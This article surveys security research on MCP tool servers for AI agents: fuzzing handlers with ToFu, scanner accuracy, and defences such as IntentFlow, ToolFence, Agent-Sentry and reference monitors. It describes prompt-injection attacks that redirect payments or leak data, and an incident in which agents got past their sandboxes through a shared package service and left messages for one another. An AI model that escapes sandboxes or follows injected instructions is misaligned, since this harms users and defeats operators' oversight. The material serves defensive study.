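An auditor who runs a tool can see what it does with an input, even if the code is misleading or someone has turned off a login check. The usual method is fuzzing, in which a program calls the software thousands of times with unusual inputs and checks for failures. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations, so its inputs gradually reach deeper into the program.

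A fuzzer needs a rule, called an oracle, for deciding when something has gone wrong. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but tool handlers often fail without crashing. If `read_file` receives the path `../plans.txt` and opens that file, it returns the text just as it would for `notes.txt`, and the fuzzer records a success. A crash-based fuzzer might instead report the repaired handler, because it rejects the same path with an error.

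### How ToFu tests an argument

ToFu, a fuzzer that Ananto and colleagues published in October 2026, tests for these silent failures. It gets its rules from the tool's description. For example, the description of `read_file` mentions the project folder, so a fuzzer can test whether the handler reads files outside it.

ToFu has 74 checks. Each specifies the arguments it applies to, bad values to try, the property that should hold, and what to record during the call. Eleven checks run on every call, and 35 run when relevant evidence appears, such as a record of an opened file. Another 27 run only if a language model selects them for the tool, and one never runs.

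Suppose the project folder is `/srv/work`. ToFu would test `path` like this:

1. It reads the tool's name, description and schema.
2. A model, GPT-4.1, picks the checks that fit, including one for path traversal. It also writes a rule for what the tool should do with a bad value. Some tools should accept it, and others should return something harmless, such as an empty list. `read_file` should raise an error.
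3. The model writes about ten starting inputs that fit the schema, adapting them from a bank of known bad values. One might be `../plans.txt`.
4. The fuzzer calls the handler with these inputs and variations of them for 60 seconds. It manages roughly 43 calls a second because it no longer consults the model.
5. A tracer, a small piece of monitoring code, records every path the handler opens. The check then tests whether each one is really inside the project folder.

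For `../plans.txt`, the tracer records that the handler opened `/srv/plans.txt`, and ToFu reports a path traversal. ToFu doesn't use the model to reach this verdict. It takes the location of the project folder from the test configuration, since the description doesn't give it.

ToFu's tracers also cover network connections and program launches, but they work only inside Python servers. For JavaScript servers, ToFu has to rely mostly on the outcome. It reports a flaw when a check classifies an input as bad but the tool neither rejects it nor returns an agreed harmless value.

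Acceptance alone is weaker evidence than a record of the opened file, because a handler that silently removed the two dots and opened a file inside the project folder would also have "accepted" `../plans.txt`. Of ToFu's 508 initial reports, 326 were based on a dangerous operation or an unescaped value that ToFu had observed directly, and the other 182 were based on acceptance alone.

Checking whether hostile inputs were accepted was enough to find a flaw in a JavaScript tool that takes screenshots of web pages. The `url` argument was described as "The URL of the webpage to screenshot", but the handler checked only that the value was a well-formed address. Addresses that start with `file:` pass that check and lead to files on the server's disk. The handler opened them in its browser and returned pictures of the contents. The developer had assumed that every address would lead to a web page.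 The fix is to accept only web addresses and refuse those that lead to private services.

### From 1,404 repositories to 253 flaws

Ananto and colleagues started from a public catalogue of MCP servers. Most of the servers dropped out before ToFu could test them properly:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the catalogue | 13,875 |
| Distinct, active server repositories with at least ten stars | 2,222 |
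| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| Offered at least one tool | 1,404 |
| Installed correctly and listed their tools | 482 |
| Ran at least one tool call | 417 |
| Completed at least one call successfully | 273 |

Many servers need a password, a paid account or another program before they do anything. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), another system that runs MCP servers to test them, met similar obstacles. It plants recognisable text in files, settings and tool inputs, then looks for that text in what the model would receive. It found such text in the output of 12 of the 33 servers that it could run a second time. (Not all of these are flaws, since returning a file's text is the whole purpose of some tools.)

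The 273 servers are therefore not a random sample. They probably include too many small tools that work on local files, and too few that connect to company accounts.

ToFu reported 508 candidate flaws in 147 of the 273 servers. The researchers reproduced them by hand and read the code, rejecting 103 as harmless and 152 as duplicates. This left 253 flaws in 118 servers:

| Kind of flaw | Number | False assumption | Consequence | Repair |
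|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Whatever displays the result will treat it as plain text | A browser may treat part of it as a script | Encode the text for the place that displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The path stays in the intended folder | The tool reads or changes other files | Path containment |
| Log injection | 58 | The value fits on one line | A caller can add false entries to a log | Encode line breaks |
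| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The address belongs to a public website | The tool contacts private services | Check the real destination |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The named file is safe to send out | A private file leaves the computer | Limit what the tool can read and where it can send it |
| Command injection | 3 | The value is only data | Part of it runs as a command | Leave out the shell |
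| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Nothing remains after the call | A file stays on the disk | Delete it when the call ends |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253 flaws, or 68%. How much harm they do depends on what reads the output. Suppose a tool replies "Saved: Tuesday's agenda", repeating the title it received. If a web page displays the reply without encoding it, a script in the title could run in somebody's browser. If only the model reads the reply, it gets back text it has just written.

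Log injection matters when people or programs rely on the log, for example to find out who deleted a file. It matters much less when the log is debugging output that nobody keeps, and the researchers' guidelines rate such cases as low impact.

The other five kinds account for 80 flaws, so at most 80 of the 273 servers (29%) can have one of them. That share is still high, but it is a better guide to serious danger than 118 servers (43%). The larger figure also depends on the reflected-output check, which the team added during development after a test run turned up flaws that no existing check covered. Without that check, the total would have been 138 flaws.

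Such tests can damage the machine they run on, because a flawed handler carries out bad requests. One server deleted files outside its workspace during the tests, and another followed a path outside its notes folder. A third closed terminal sessions it didn't own, and a fourth started processes without limit. Ananto and colleagues ran each fuzzer in a sandbox and advise others to do the same.

### What each part of ToFu contributes

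The researchers also removed parts of ToFu one at a time and repeated the test on the 273 servers. Nobody reviewed these results by hand, so the numbers are higher than the final count:

| Version of ToFu | Candidate flaws | Path traversals among them |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (average of three runs) | 430 | 101 |
| Standard starting inputs instead of the model's | 396 | 91 |
| Only the eleven checks that always run | 311 | 0 |
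| Both of these changes | 293 | 0 |
| No starting inputs at all | 244 | 1 |

The quality of the starting inputs matters more than whether a model writes them. Random variation is unlikely to produce a meaningful path or web address from scratch, but a standard list of bad values works nearly as well as a list written by a model.

For the third row, the researchers had switched off every check that doesn't always run, including those that evidence would normally trigger. This removed the path check, and any version without one will miss path traversals, whoever chose the checks. The row therefore doesn't show that the model's choice of checks is essential for finding them.

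The opposite experiment, which ran every check on every tool, is a better test of the model's choices. It more than doubled the number of reports. On the tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. The model thus helps mainly by excluding checks that don't fit, such as a path check on an argument that isn't a path.

The model does leave out some checks that it should have chosen. The version with every check found 13 real flaws, in five servers, that ToFu had missed:

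- Five were server-side request forgeries in a WordPress server, which would fetch any site address it was given, including one on the local machine. The repair is to check the destination. ToFu missed these because the model had picked a check that needs a tracer, although the server was in JavaScript.
- Seven were log injections and one was a reflected output.

Thirteen is a minimum, because this experiment could find only flaws that one of the 74 checks recognises.

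A single run also misses some candidates. The three complete runs found 436, 428 and 427, but only 342 appeared in all three. Ananto and colleagues also tested 34 of the servers for up to 24 hours, and 22 of the 253 confirmed flaws appeared only in those long runs. The other 239 servers probably contain more flaws that only a long run would find. A developer whose tool passes one 60-second run has some evidence that it is safe, but should run the fuzzer again.

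### Six analysers on the same servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers. If an analyser's results were unrelated to ToFu's, about 43% of the servers it flagged would be among ToFu's 118 by chance. The last column gives this expected overlap for each analyser, as a number of servers.

| Analyser | What it does | Servers flagged | Also among ToFu's 118 | Expected by chance |
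|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reviews each tool's code | 119 | 71 | 51 |
| CodeQL | Applies general security rules to code | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| ToolFuzz | Has an agent use each tool and looks for errors | 92 | 56 | 40 |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis only | Traces arguments to sinks | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed | Has an agent trigger the flaw | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Looks mainly at descriptions, and compares them with the code | 46 | 23 | 20 |

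These figures can't be used to rank the analysers, because the 118 servers are what remained after people had reviewed ToFu's reports, while the other analysers' figures mostly include everything they flagged. The sample also favours ToFu, because it contains only servers that ToFu could run. CodeQL doesn't need to run a server and could have examined all 1,404 repositories.

VIPER-MCP's code analysis agrees with ToFu most often, on 36 of 48 servers. Both trace what happens to an argument. Cisco's scanner overlaps with ToFu hardly more than chance would predict. In an earlier test by Sun and colleagues, it flagged nearly as many servers without known flaws (32 of 130) as with them (35 of 130). Cisco's rules flag powerful abilities, such as sending email or running PowerShell scripts. An operator may well want to know about those, but a powerful tool can have a good handler.

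The analysers often disagreed because they had tested different things. On a server for Google's office programs, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and ToFu found nothing. The alerts concerned issues such as sensitive values in logs rather than tool arguments, and ToFu had hardly tested the server because only one of the server's tools worked without a Google account. On a server for the Sitecore publishing system, ToFu tried all 123 tools, and all but one failed at the login. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven of the tools from reading the code, but confirming these findings requires a working Sitecore installation.

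Of the servers that another analyser flagged but ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. ToFu also can't detect problems that don't show up in a single call, such as the gap between checking a path and opening it.

VIPER-MCP can fail to confirm a flaw because it relies on an agent to call the tool. On one server, its code analysis found a route that ToFu reported as a server-side request forgery, but the agent supplied an ordinary public address, so VIPER-MCP confirmed nothing. ToFu passes bad values straight to the tool. This finds more flaws in handlers, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could get a model to send the same values.

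### Tools that are meant to run code

Some tools are meant to run whatever code they receive. In the comparison, VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits on four servers where ToFu reported nothing, and all four were in tools of this kind. One runs AppleScript, a language for controlling programs on a Mac, and two run Python. VIPER-MCP is supposed to ignore such tools, but the model that judges its results counted these four.

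ToFu called the AppleScript tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert. According to the tool's description, its argument is a script, so none of the selected checks treated a script as a bad value. The handler worked as its author had described and needs no repair.

The operator may still have made the closed-world assumption that only the user decides what code the agent runs. If the agent also reads web pages, a stranger may be able to influence that code. VIPER-MCP's result is a fair warning about giving such an agent this tool, but a poor reason to report a vulnerability to the tool's author. The fix is up to the operator, who can run the tool in a sandbox or keep it away from agents that read untrusted pages.

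An auditor should therefore list such tools separately instead of counting them as either flawed or safe. It is not always clear which tools belong on that list. For example, ToFu reported a command injection in a server called `mcp-server-commands`, whose name suggests that it is meant to run commands. Because ToFu relies on descriptions, a developer could also make some findings disappear by describing the tool more broadly. The broader description would at least warn the operator, but it would not make the tool safer.

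### Why 118 in 273 and 106 in 39,884 don't conflict

ToFu found flaws in 43% of the servers it tested. Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 new flaws in 39,884 repositories, which is about one for every 376. Neither figure shows that the other is wrong, because the studies counted different things:

- Sun and colleagues divided by all the repositories they scanned. Ananto and colleagues divided by the 273 servers that completed a call, having lost four-fifths of the repositories with tools on the way. Divided by all 1,404, their result would be 8%.
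- Only 74 of ToFu's 253 flaws are of the three kinds that VIPER-MCP looks for.
- VIPER-MCP had to trigger each flaw through an agent, whereas ToFu called the tools directly.
- The 106 flaws were all previously unknown, whereas ToFu's total could include known ones.

VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits in 11 of the 273 servers that ToFu had already managed to run, or 4%, about fifteen times its rate in the large survey. Leaving out the four tools meant to run code, the rate is still 2.6%. This comparison gives a rough idea of how much the choice of servers matters. The rest of the gap between the two studies' rates reflects differences in what counted as a flaw.

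### Testing servers on the open internet

While ToFu tests copies of servers that researchers install themselves, *Exposed by Design*, from August 2026, tested servers that their owners had already put on the internet. Its author, Nicolás Padilla, searched eleven sources, including software catalogues and records of website certificates, in four rounds during July and confirmed 640 MCP servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with a 34-module program. Thirteen modules examine what a server publishes about itself, and 21 send it requests, though Padilla didn't run the modules that could overload a server.

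After checking findings by hand, Padilla filed 68 security advisories. Nineteen were public when the paper came out, and three of those appear in it as case studies:

| Tool | False assumption | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search of a document collection | A search term is only text to look for | A caller could change the database query | The maintainer released a patch |
| A tool that fetches web addresses | Callers would name public pages | The server tried to contact an internal address of its cloud provider | Allow only approved sites |
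| A server that builds instructions for a model | An argument is only material for the model to work on | A caller could add instructions | Escape the characters that separate sections |

In the second case, the tool took 11.9 seconds to respond when given the internal address, compared with 0.3 seconds otherwise. Padilla concludes from this delay that the server could reach the address. The delay does suggest that the server tried, but an attempt that got no answer would also be slow.

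The 68 checked findings are stronger evidence than the paper's larger totals, which include 38 servers with command injection and 29 with server-side request forgery. These figures come from automatic signals such as timing, and Padilla warns that nobody has measured how often the modules are right.

The prominent figure of 91.8% is easy to misread. It is the share of tested servers that lacked OAuth, a standard way to log in and grant limited access, but some of those servers required a fixed password or key instead. Only one round counted the servers whose tools needed no credentials at all, which were 106 of 464, or 23%.

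The second is that 687 tools were listed as running shell commands for anyone who connected. Padilla identified these from their names and descriptions, so some might not actually run a stranger's command. The same shell tool can be reasonable on a developer's own computer and dangerous at a public address.

Such results go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Their owners may not have fixed anything, since the same code can reappear at another address. The study also leaves out servers that use stdio.

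### How often scanners are right

Most operators will rely on a ready-made scanner rather than build their own fuzzer. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested how far such scanners can be trusted. They used AI agents to install servers and to diagnose and repair failures. This gave them 64,611 distinct servers, of which more than 37,288 could run. That is by far the largest set of working servers in any of these studies, although a server can answer messages even if its tools lack the accounts they need.

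Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, which is of little help to somebody choosing between them. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also often gave different results. More than half the servers could still have flaws, because one server can have several alerts.

*After the Party* (2026) found similar disagreement among scanners of "skills", packages of instructions and code that add abilities to OpenClaw agents. Of the 61,990 skills that three scanners had all assessed, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three. The scanners looked at different features, so their disagreement doesn't show which of them was wrong, but whether a skill appears dangerous depends heavily on which scanner an operator uses.

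Some kinds of scanner alert are much more reliable than others. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one person checked 294 findings from a scanner of MCP servers, 42 from each of seven categories, and 56% were correct. Between 79% and 93% were correct when the scanner only had to recognise a specific pattern, such as a program that doesn't fix the versions of the packages it uses. Only 17% to 24% were correct when the answer depended on what the code later did with a value, such as whether a string reached a shell. These figures are somewhat low because the reviewer counted undecidable cases as wrong. Even so, most alerts about strings reaching a shell were false, and an auditor would have to trace each value or run the tool to find the real ones.

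## Repairs in the tool, the dispatcher and the model

When an audit finds a missing check, the tool's author can add it to the handler, or the operator can add it to the dispatcher. Either can also try to get the model to make fewer bad calls. The handler has the final value and access to whatever that value leads to. The dispatcher has the user's request as well as the call. The model receives nearly all the relevant text, but nobody can guarantee what it will write.

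### Checks in the tool

Microsoft tells developers who use its Agent Framework to treat arguments from a model as untrusted, like user input to a web service. A strict schema is a reasonable start, and AWS recommends one for every tool, with fixed lists of values where possible and another validation step just before the tool runs. The handler still has to check what a value means, for example that a file name resolves to a path inside the allowed directory.

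Suppose a small firm has an agent that pays its bills, using this tool:

```python
def send_money(recipient, amount):
    bank.transfer(recipient, amount)
```

Any account number passes a schema check here. A narrower tool leaves the model much less to choose:

```python
def pay_bill(bill_id, context):
    bill = approved_bills.find(bill_id, firm=context.firm)
    if bill is None or bill.paid or bill.amount > context.limit:
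        raise ValueError("No payable bill with that number")
    bank.transfer(bill.recipient, bill.amount)
```

The model supplies only `bill_id`. The recipient and the amount come from a bill that an employee has approved. The dispatcher fills in `context`, which holds the firm's identity and spending limit and doesn't appear in the schema, so no tool call can raise the limit. Codex CLI lacked this separation when it took its sandbox boundary from the model's own call. Google's Agent Development Kit has the separation built in. The model sets a tool's arguments, and the developer sets a "Tool Context" that the tool can use to check them.

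A check in the handler works for every caller, including programs that contact the server without a model. The handler is also the right place to catch problems that depend on the machine. If a user asks for `latest/report.txt` and `latest` is a link to another folder, the call matches the request, and only code that follows the link can find the problem. Likewise, a search for `--help` needs the `--` separator even when the user typed the pattern.

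The drawback is the amount of work these repairs take. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and examined 41 repairs. The average repair changed 204 lines across three or four files, though a few large commits could account for much of that. Repairs arrived an average of 37 days after the flaw became public, and four of the 41 left the flaw exploitable.

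Markdownify is a server that converts web pages to plain formatted text. Its developers had assumed that every address would lead to a public page, so the tool could also fetch pages from private services. They patched it to accept only web addresses and refuse private IP addresses, but a user pointed out that the patch could still be bypassed. The patch tests the host name as written, so a name that leads to a private IP address might pass the test. A more complete repair would look up the name first and test the resulting IP address.

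Even a perfect handler has no record of what the user asked for. If the user wants to pay the electricity bill and the model picks the approved bill for office furniture, `pay_bill` receives a valid bill number and pays the furniture bill.

### Reference monitors and provenance labels

The dispatcher can compare a call with the user's request. This check is dependable only if it works as a reference monitor, meaning that every action passes through it and nothing it controls can change its rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also recommends keeping the monitor small, since every extra feature is another place for a mistake. The monitor can consist of several checkpoints, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, as long as together they cover every action.

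A gap in coverage contributed to the incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Although the sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet, the agents could download software packages through a shared service. The design relied on this service only fetching packages, but it would also make other requests for the agents, and agents in separate sandboxes could leave messages for one another in its storage. To repair this, an operator would have to restrict the service's requests and give each sandbox its own storage.

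A monitor also needs information on which to base its decisions. One useful kind is a provenance label, a record of where a value came from, such as "user" or "outside document". In ordinary code, labels spread in the same way as taint. If a program computes z from x and y, then

L(z) = L(x) ∪ L(y),

where L(x) is the set of labels on x. An operator could then forbid any payment whose recipient has the label "outside document". Microsoft offers a component called FIDES for rules of this kind, which control what untrusted data may drive which sensitive tools.

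The union rule is much less useful for a language model, which mixes everything in its context. Once the model has read one web page, everything it writes counts as coming from outside. A monitor can avoid this by labelling each argument after the model has written it. The monitor searches for the argument's value in the user's request and in each document, then gives the argument the label of the source where it finds a match. This can fail if the model has reworded the value, but a model normally has to copy an email address or an account number exactly.

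### A recipient the user never chose

A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The model picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The address is well formed and the directory is trusted, so neither a schema check nor a provenance check catches the error.

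Their system, IntentFlow, handles the call like this:

1. A model turns the user's request into an "intent contract", which lists the permitted action and the expected values. A directory of aliases translates "my manager" into `manager@company.com`.
2. The agent proposes an email to `legal-team@company.com`.
3. IntentFlow looks up the role of each argument. A recipient is "authority-bearing", because changing it changes whom the call reaches. The body of the email is only content.
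4. It finds the proposed address in the company directory and labels it as coming from an internal document.
5. It compares the address with the contract and with the words of the request. The address appears in neither, so IntentFlow blocks the call.

In general, IntentFlow allows a value for an argument only if the user's intent authorises that value for that argument and the policy permits the value's source for that kind of argument. When it approves a call, it stores a fingerprint of the arguments and checks the arguments against it just before the tool runs, so that nothing can change the call in between.

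Ameur and colleagues tested the two conditions separately. One set of 200 attacks used mostly hostile documents, and another set of 50 used wrong values from trusted sources. Each set had an equal number of harmless tasks, and all three versions in the table completed all of them.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded, of 200 | Attacks from trusted sources that succeeded, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 101 | 50 |
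| Intent only | 74 | 2 |
| IntentFlow, with added checks on database queries and addresses | 24 | 0 |

IntentFlow blocked all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments, such as an email's recipient. The 24 remaining attacks all changed content, such as an email's subject or a file's text. An attacker may therefore still be able to put a misleading sentence in an email, but can't change who receives it.

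These results assume perfect information. The benchmark supplied the intent contracts and identified the hostile documents, and people had declared the role of each argument. When software had to infer these roles in other companies' tools, it missed about a quarter of the authority-bearing arguments, so IntentFlow would apply weaker checks to them. IntentFlow can also be too strict. In a separate test, it allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests to contact various services. Asking the user about doubtful cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answers correctly.

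### A payment that keeps the right amount

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) applies a similar idea to payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, but a stranger's message causes the model to pay someone called Mallory instead. The tool and the amount still match the user's request, so a list of permitted tools wouldn't stop the payment.

Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model reads the user's request and a set of reviewed tool definitions. It writes a permission that can be summarised as follows:

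| Part of the permission | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | `send_money` |
| Recipient | BillPay |
| Amount | $100 |
| Uses left | 1 |

When the agent proposes a payment to Mallory, ordinary code compares the call with the permission and rejects it because the recipient differs. If the agent then proposes the payment to BillPay, the code reserves the permission's single use, makes the payment and marks the permission as used, so a second identical payment would fail.

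A user who doesn't know the recipient may say "pay whoever is named in this bill". The permission can then require that the name come from a particular field in a particular tool's result. This excludes names from other messages, but anyone who can edit the bill can still choose the recipient.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the material. With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence stopped every attack, as did two other defences. One of these, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a restricted program and tracks every value as the program runs. It completed far fewer harmless tasks (43.1%) and took almost thirteen times as long as an unprotected agent.

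| | IntentFlow | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 24 of 200, compared with all 200 without a defence | None on AgentDojo, compared with 21.2% without a defence |
| Harmless tasks completed | All 200 ordinary tasks and 46 of 50 hard ones | 64.3%, compared with 66.3% without a defence |
| Extra time | Typically 64 milliseconds per call, plus a model call to write the contract | 63% per task |

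The attack figures for IntentFlow and ToolFence are not comparable, because IntentFlow's main test assumed that every attack had already misled the model, while ToolFence's test included attacks that had no effect on the model. When Ameur and colleagues tested IntentFlow with a live model, the model made a bad tool call in only 17 of 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17.

The best evidence for checking arguments is an experiment in which Li and colleagues removed the argument check from ToolFence. On a different benchmark, with Llama 3.3, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed.

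ToolFence did much worse against AgentLAB, a benchmark in which an attacker spreads misleading text over many steps of a task. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Some of the harmful steps looked necessary to the task, so the permissions allowed them.

### Defences with assumptions of their own

Both systems assume that the user wrote everything in the request. IntentFlow accepts any value that appears in the request, and even a fragment of one, so `ager@company.com` would pass if the user had typed the manager's full address. But people often paste other people's emails into a request, and an address in the pasted text would count as the user's choice although someone else wrote it. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in one task of a test, where the request itself gave the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord. That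 task produced all five of the bad calls that got past the strictest version of their permissions in the test.

IntentFlow also relies on its directory of aliases. If the directory still maps "my manager" to someone who left the team last month, IntentFlow will approve the wrong recipient.

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, take a different approach, which avoids writing rules for each task. Agent-Sentry learns from an agent's earlier runs. It records which source supplied each argument and uses these records to judge new calls in up to three stages:

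1. A classifier looks at the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
2. A list of known values settles some of the doubtful cases, for example when a payment goes to an account the firm has paid before.
3. A language model compares whatever is left with the user's request.

On recorded runs from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. On a larger set that the researchers built, only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model, which keeps the overhead low. They acknowledge that a fake invoice that looks just like a real one could get through.

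Agent-Sentry treats outside text that tools return as untrusted, but it treats the tools' own code as trusted. The audits give good reason to doubt that code, since ToFu's testers confirmed flaws in 118 of the 273 servers they could test. This matters because Agent-Sentry checks only calls that change something, such as sending an email. A call to `read_file` only retrieves information, so Agent-Sentry wouldn't stop it from opening a file outside the project folder. Agent-Sentry might block a later attempt to email the contents, but by then the file's text would already be in the model's context and on the model provider's servers.

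An operator who adds a monitor still needs sound handlers, because even if the monitor establishes that the user asked for `notes.txt`, the handler determines which file actually opens.

### Warnings in tool descriptions

Repairing a handler requires access to its code, which an operator who uses someone else's server may not have. SpellSmith, a system by Shi and colleagues, avoids this requirement by rewriting the tool's description to include a security warning. For `read_file`, the warning might be that the path can come from untrusted text and that the model should refuse requests for files outside the project folder. SpellSmith can also add a "reflection" step, in which the model reconsiders a call before the dispatcher runs it.

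Such warnings are rare at present. Of 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined, only 7% had descriptions with any security guidance.

The researchers wrote 792 malicious requests based on the 53 vulnerabilities and gave them to GPT-4o. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once:

| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 3.2% |
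| General warning about this class of flaw | 28.4% | 1.5% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Warning matched to the tool | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The last figure is one request out of 792, an impressive result for changing a few sentences of text and adding one step.

Oddly, a warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a correct general one. The model may have become more suspicious of every request. All 792 requests were malicious, so a model that refused everything would have had an attack success rate of 0%. The test included no matching set of harmless requests, so it didn't measure how much useful work the warnings prevent. Most of the improvement came from the reflection step, which reduced the attack success rate to 3.2% without any warnings.

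Warnings in a tool's description can reduce bad calls but can't rule them out, because no code enforces them. The model reads them alongside any text a stranger has put in its context, and a warning that works in one case may fail with a different model or a cleverer request. Warnings also have no effect on programs that call the server directly. A correct code repair stops the bad value every time. Warnings are most useful as a stopgap, for instance in the weeks before a patch arrives.

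### What argument checks can't fix

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce the important rules outside it. The researchers accept that better training can greatly reduce successful attacks, but they object to relying on training alone because a small change in the input can change what a model does.

Explicit rules are easier to improve safely than a model. If an operator narrows the set of actions that a policy permits, every action the old policy excluded is still excluded, provided the monitor works correctly. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since it may fix one weakness and introduce another.

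But enforcing rules on tool calls solves only part of the problem. All eleven of the real attacks in the paper involved information going somewhere it shouldn't, but its table links only three of them to incomplete checking of requests, and its appendix adds a fourth, an attack on the code editor Cursor. The attacks may all involve information flow partly because ten of them came from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who often demonstrates a flaw by showing that data can leak.

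Four of the attacks show why a check on arguments may not be enough:

| Product | False assumption | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Links in an answer are harmless | Private emails could leave in a link that the user clicked | Filter links, and ask before using sensitive data |
| DeepSeek's chat service | An answer in a browser is only text | A script in the answer could take over the user's account | Keep displayed text separate from code |
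| Command-line tools that print a model's output | A terminal will only display the text | Hidden control codes could make the terminal act | Remove the codes before printing |
| Claude Code | `ping`, which tests a connection, is safe to run without approval | Secrets could leave in the name of the computer it looked up | Require approval, and limit which names the machine can look up |

In the first three rows, the harm came from text that an application displayed, so the repair belongs in that application. A monitor that examines only tool calls would have missed the text.

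The Claude Code attack did involve an argument, the name of a computer to contact. The name was well formed, so a check on its form would have accepted it, but a monitor like IntentFlow might have refused it because the user hadn't asked to contact that computer. This protection fails if the secret goes to a permitted place. Suppose a user asks an agent to post a progress report on a public project page, and the agent includes a password it read in a settings file. The tool and the page are both the ones the user asked for. IntentFlow's 24 failures have the same cause, since it checks where a message goes much more strictly than what the message contains.

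### Rules that have to change with the task

The researchers who defend the systems position admit that a monitor's rules, like a sandbox's limits, have to change with the task. Ideally, the rules would permit an action exactly when the user's instructions do. The monitor will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one, and nobody can fully verify that the rules match the instructions, because a program can't reliably apply an instruction such as "don't share anything sensitive" until somebody defines "sensitive".

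ToolFence lets an agent's permissions grow during a task. If the agent needs a tool that the original permissions left out, a separate model reviews the proposal and may approve it. When Li and colleagues turned this feature off, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence (40.1%), and attack success barely changed. The feature helped on that benchmark, but the same review can approve a permission that is too broad, and the researchers identify this as one way the slow attacks in AgentLAB succeeded.

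It makes sense to fix the rules in advance for actions that are dangerous and easy to describe, such as payments, and to allow more flexibility for actions that someone can undo. Strict rules everywhere would block some useful tasks. The origin rule for browsers, for example, would stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops.

### What companies now advise

Industry guidance published in 2026 is mostly consistent with the systems position. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies that deploy agents to treat each tool as a grant of power and to record what it is supposed to do. An update may let a read-only tool change data, so the new action should stay switched off until somebody has reviewed it. Companies should also test tools in combination, because access to private data and the ability to send messages are more dangerous together.

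OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a payment service should enforce the spending limit itself. A model that reviews tool calls can help with unclear cases but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

One of its examples shows why a spending limit isn't enough. An agent assigned to process invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both permitted, but the firm didn't ask the agent to sign new contracts. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

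In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, asks model developers to keep working on resistance to prompt injection. It asks deployers to use sandboxes, grant as little access as possible, validate inputs and outputs, and watch for unusual behaviour. It also recommends fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, which text in the context can't override. For riskier uses, it mentions a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and communication with the outside world. This is one of the few measures that address leaks through permitted destinations, although it rules out many of the jobs people want agents to do.

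The brief is much less specific about people who make tools. It defines them as a group with a role in security but doesn't list their duties as it does for deployers. It describes directories of vetted tools and suggests testing any tool from outside a directory in a sandbox before giving it real data. The value of vetting depends on the tests used, and TrendAI found that servers with a "verified" badge had no fewer reported issues than others. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide to secure design by the US National Security Agency, gives more specific advice for MCP.
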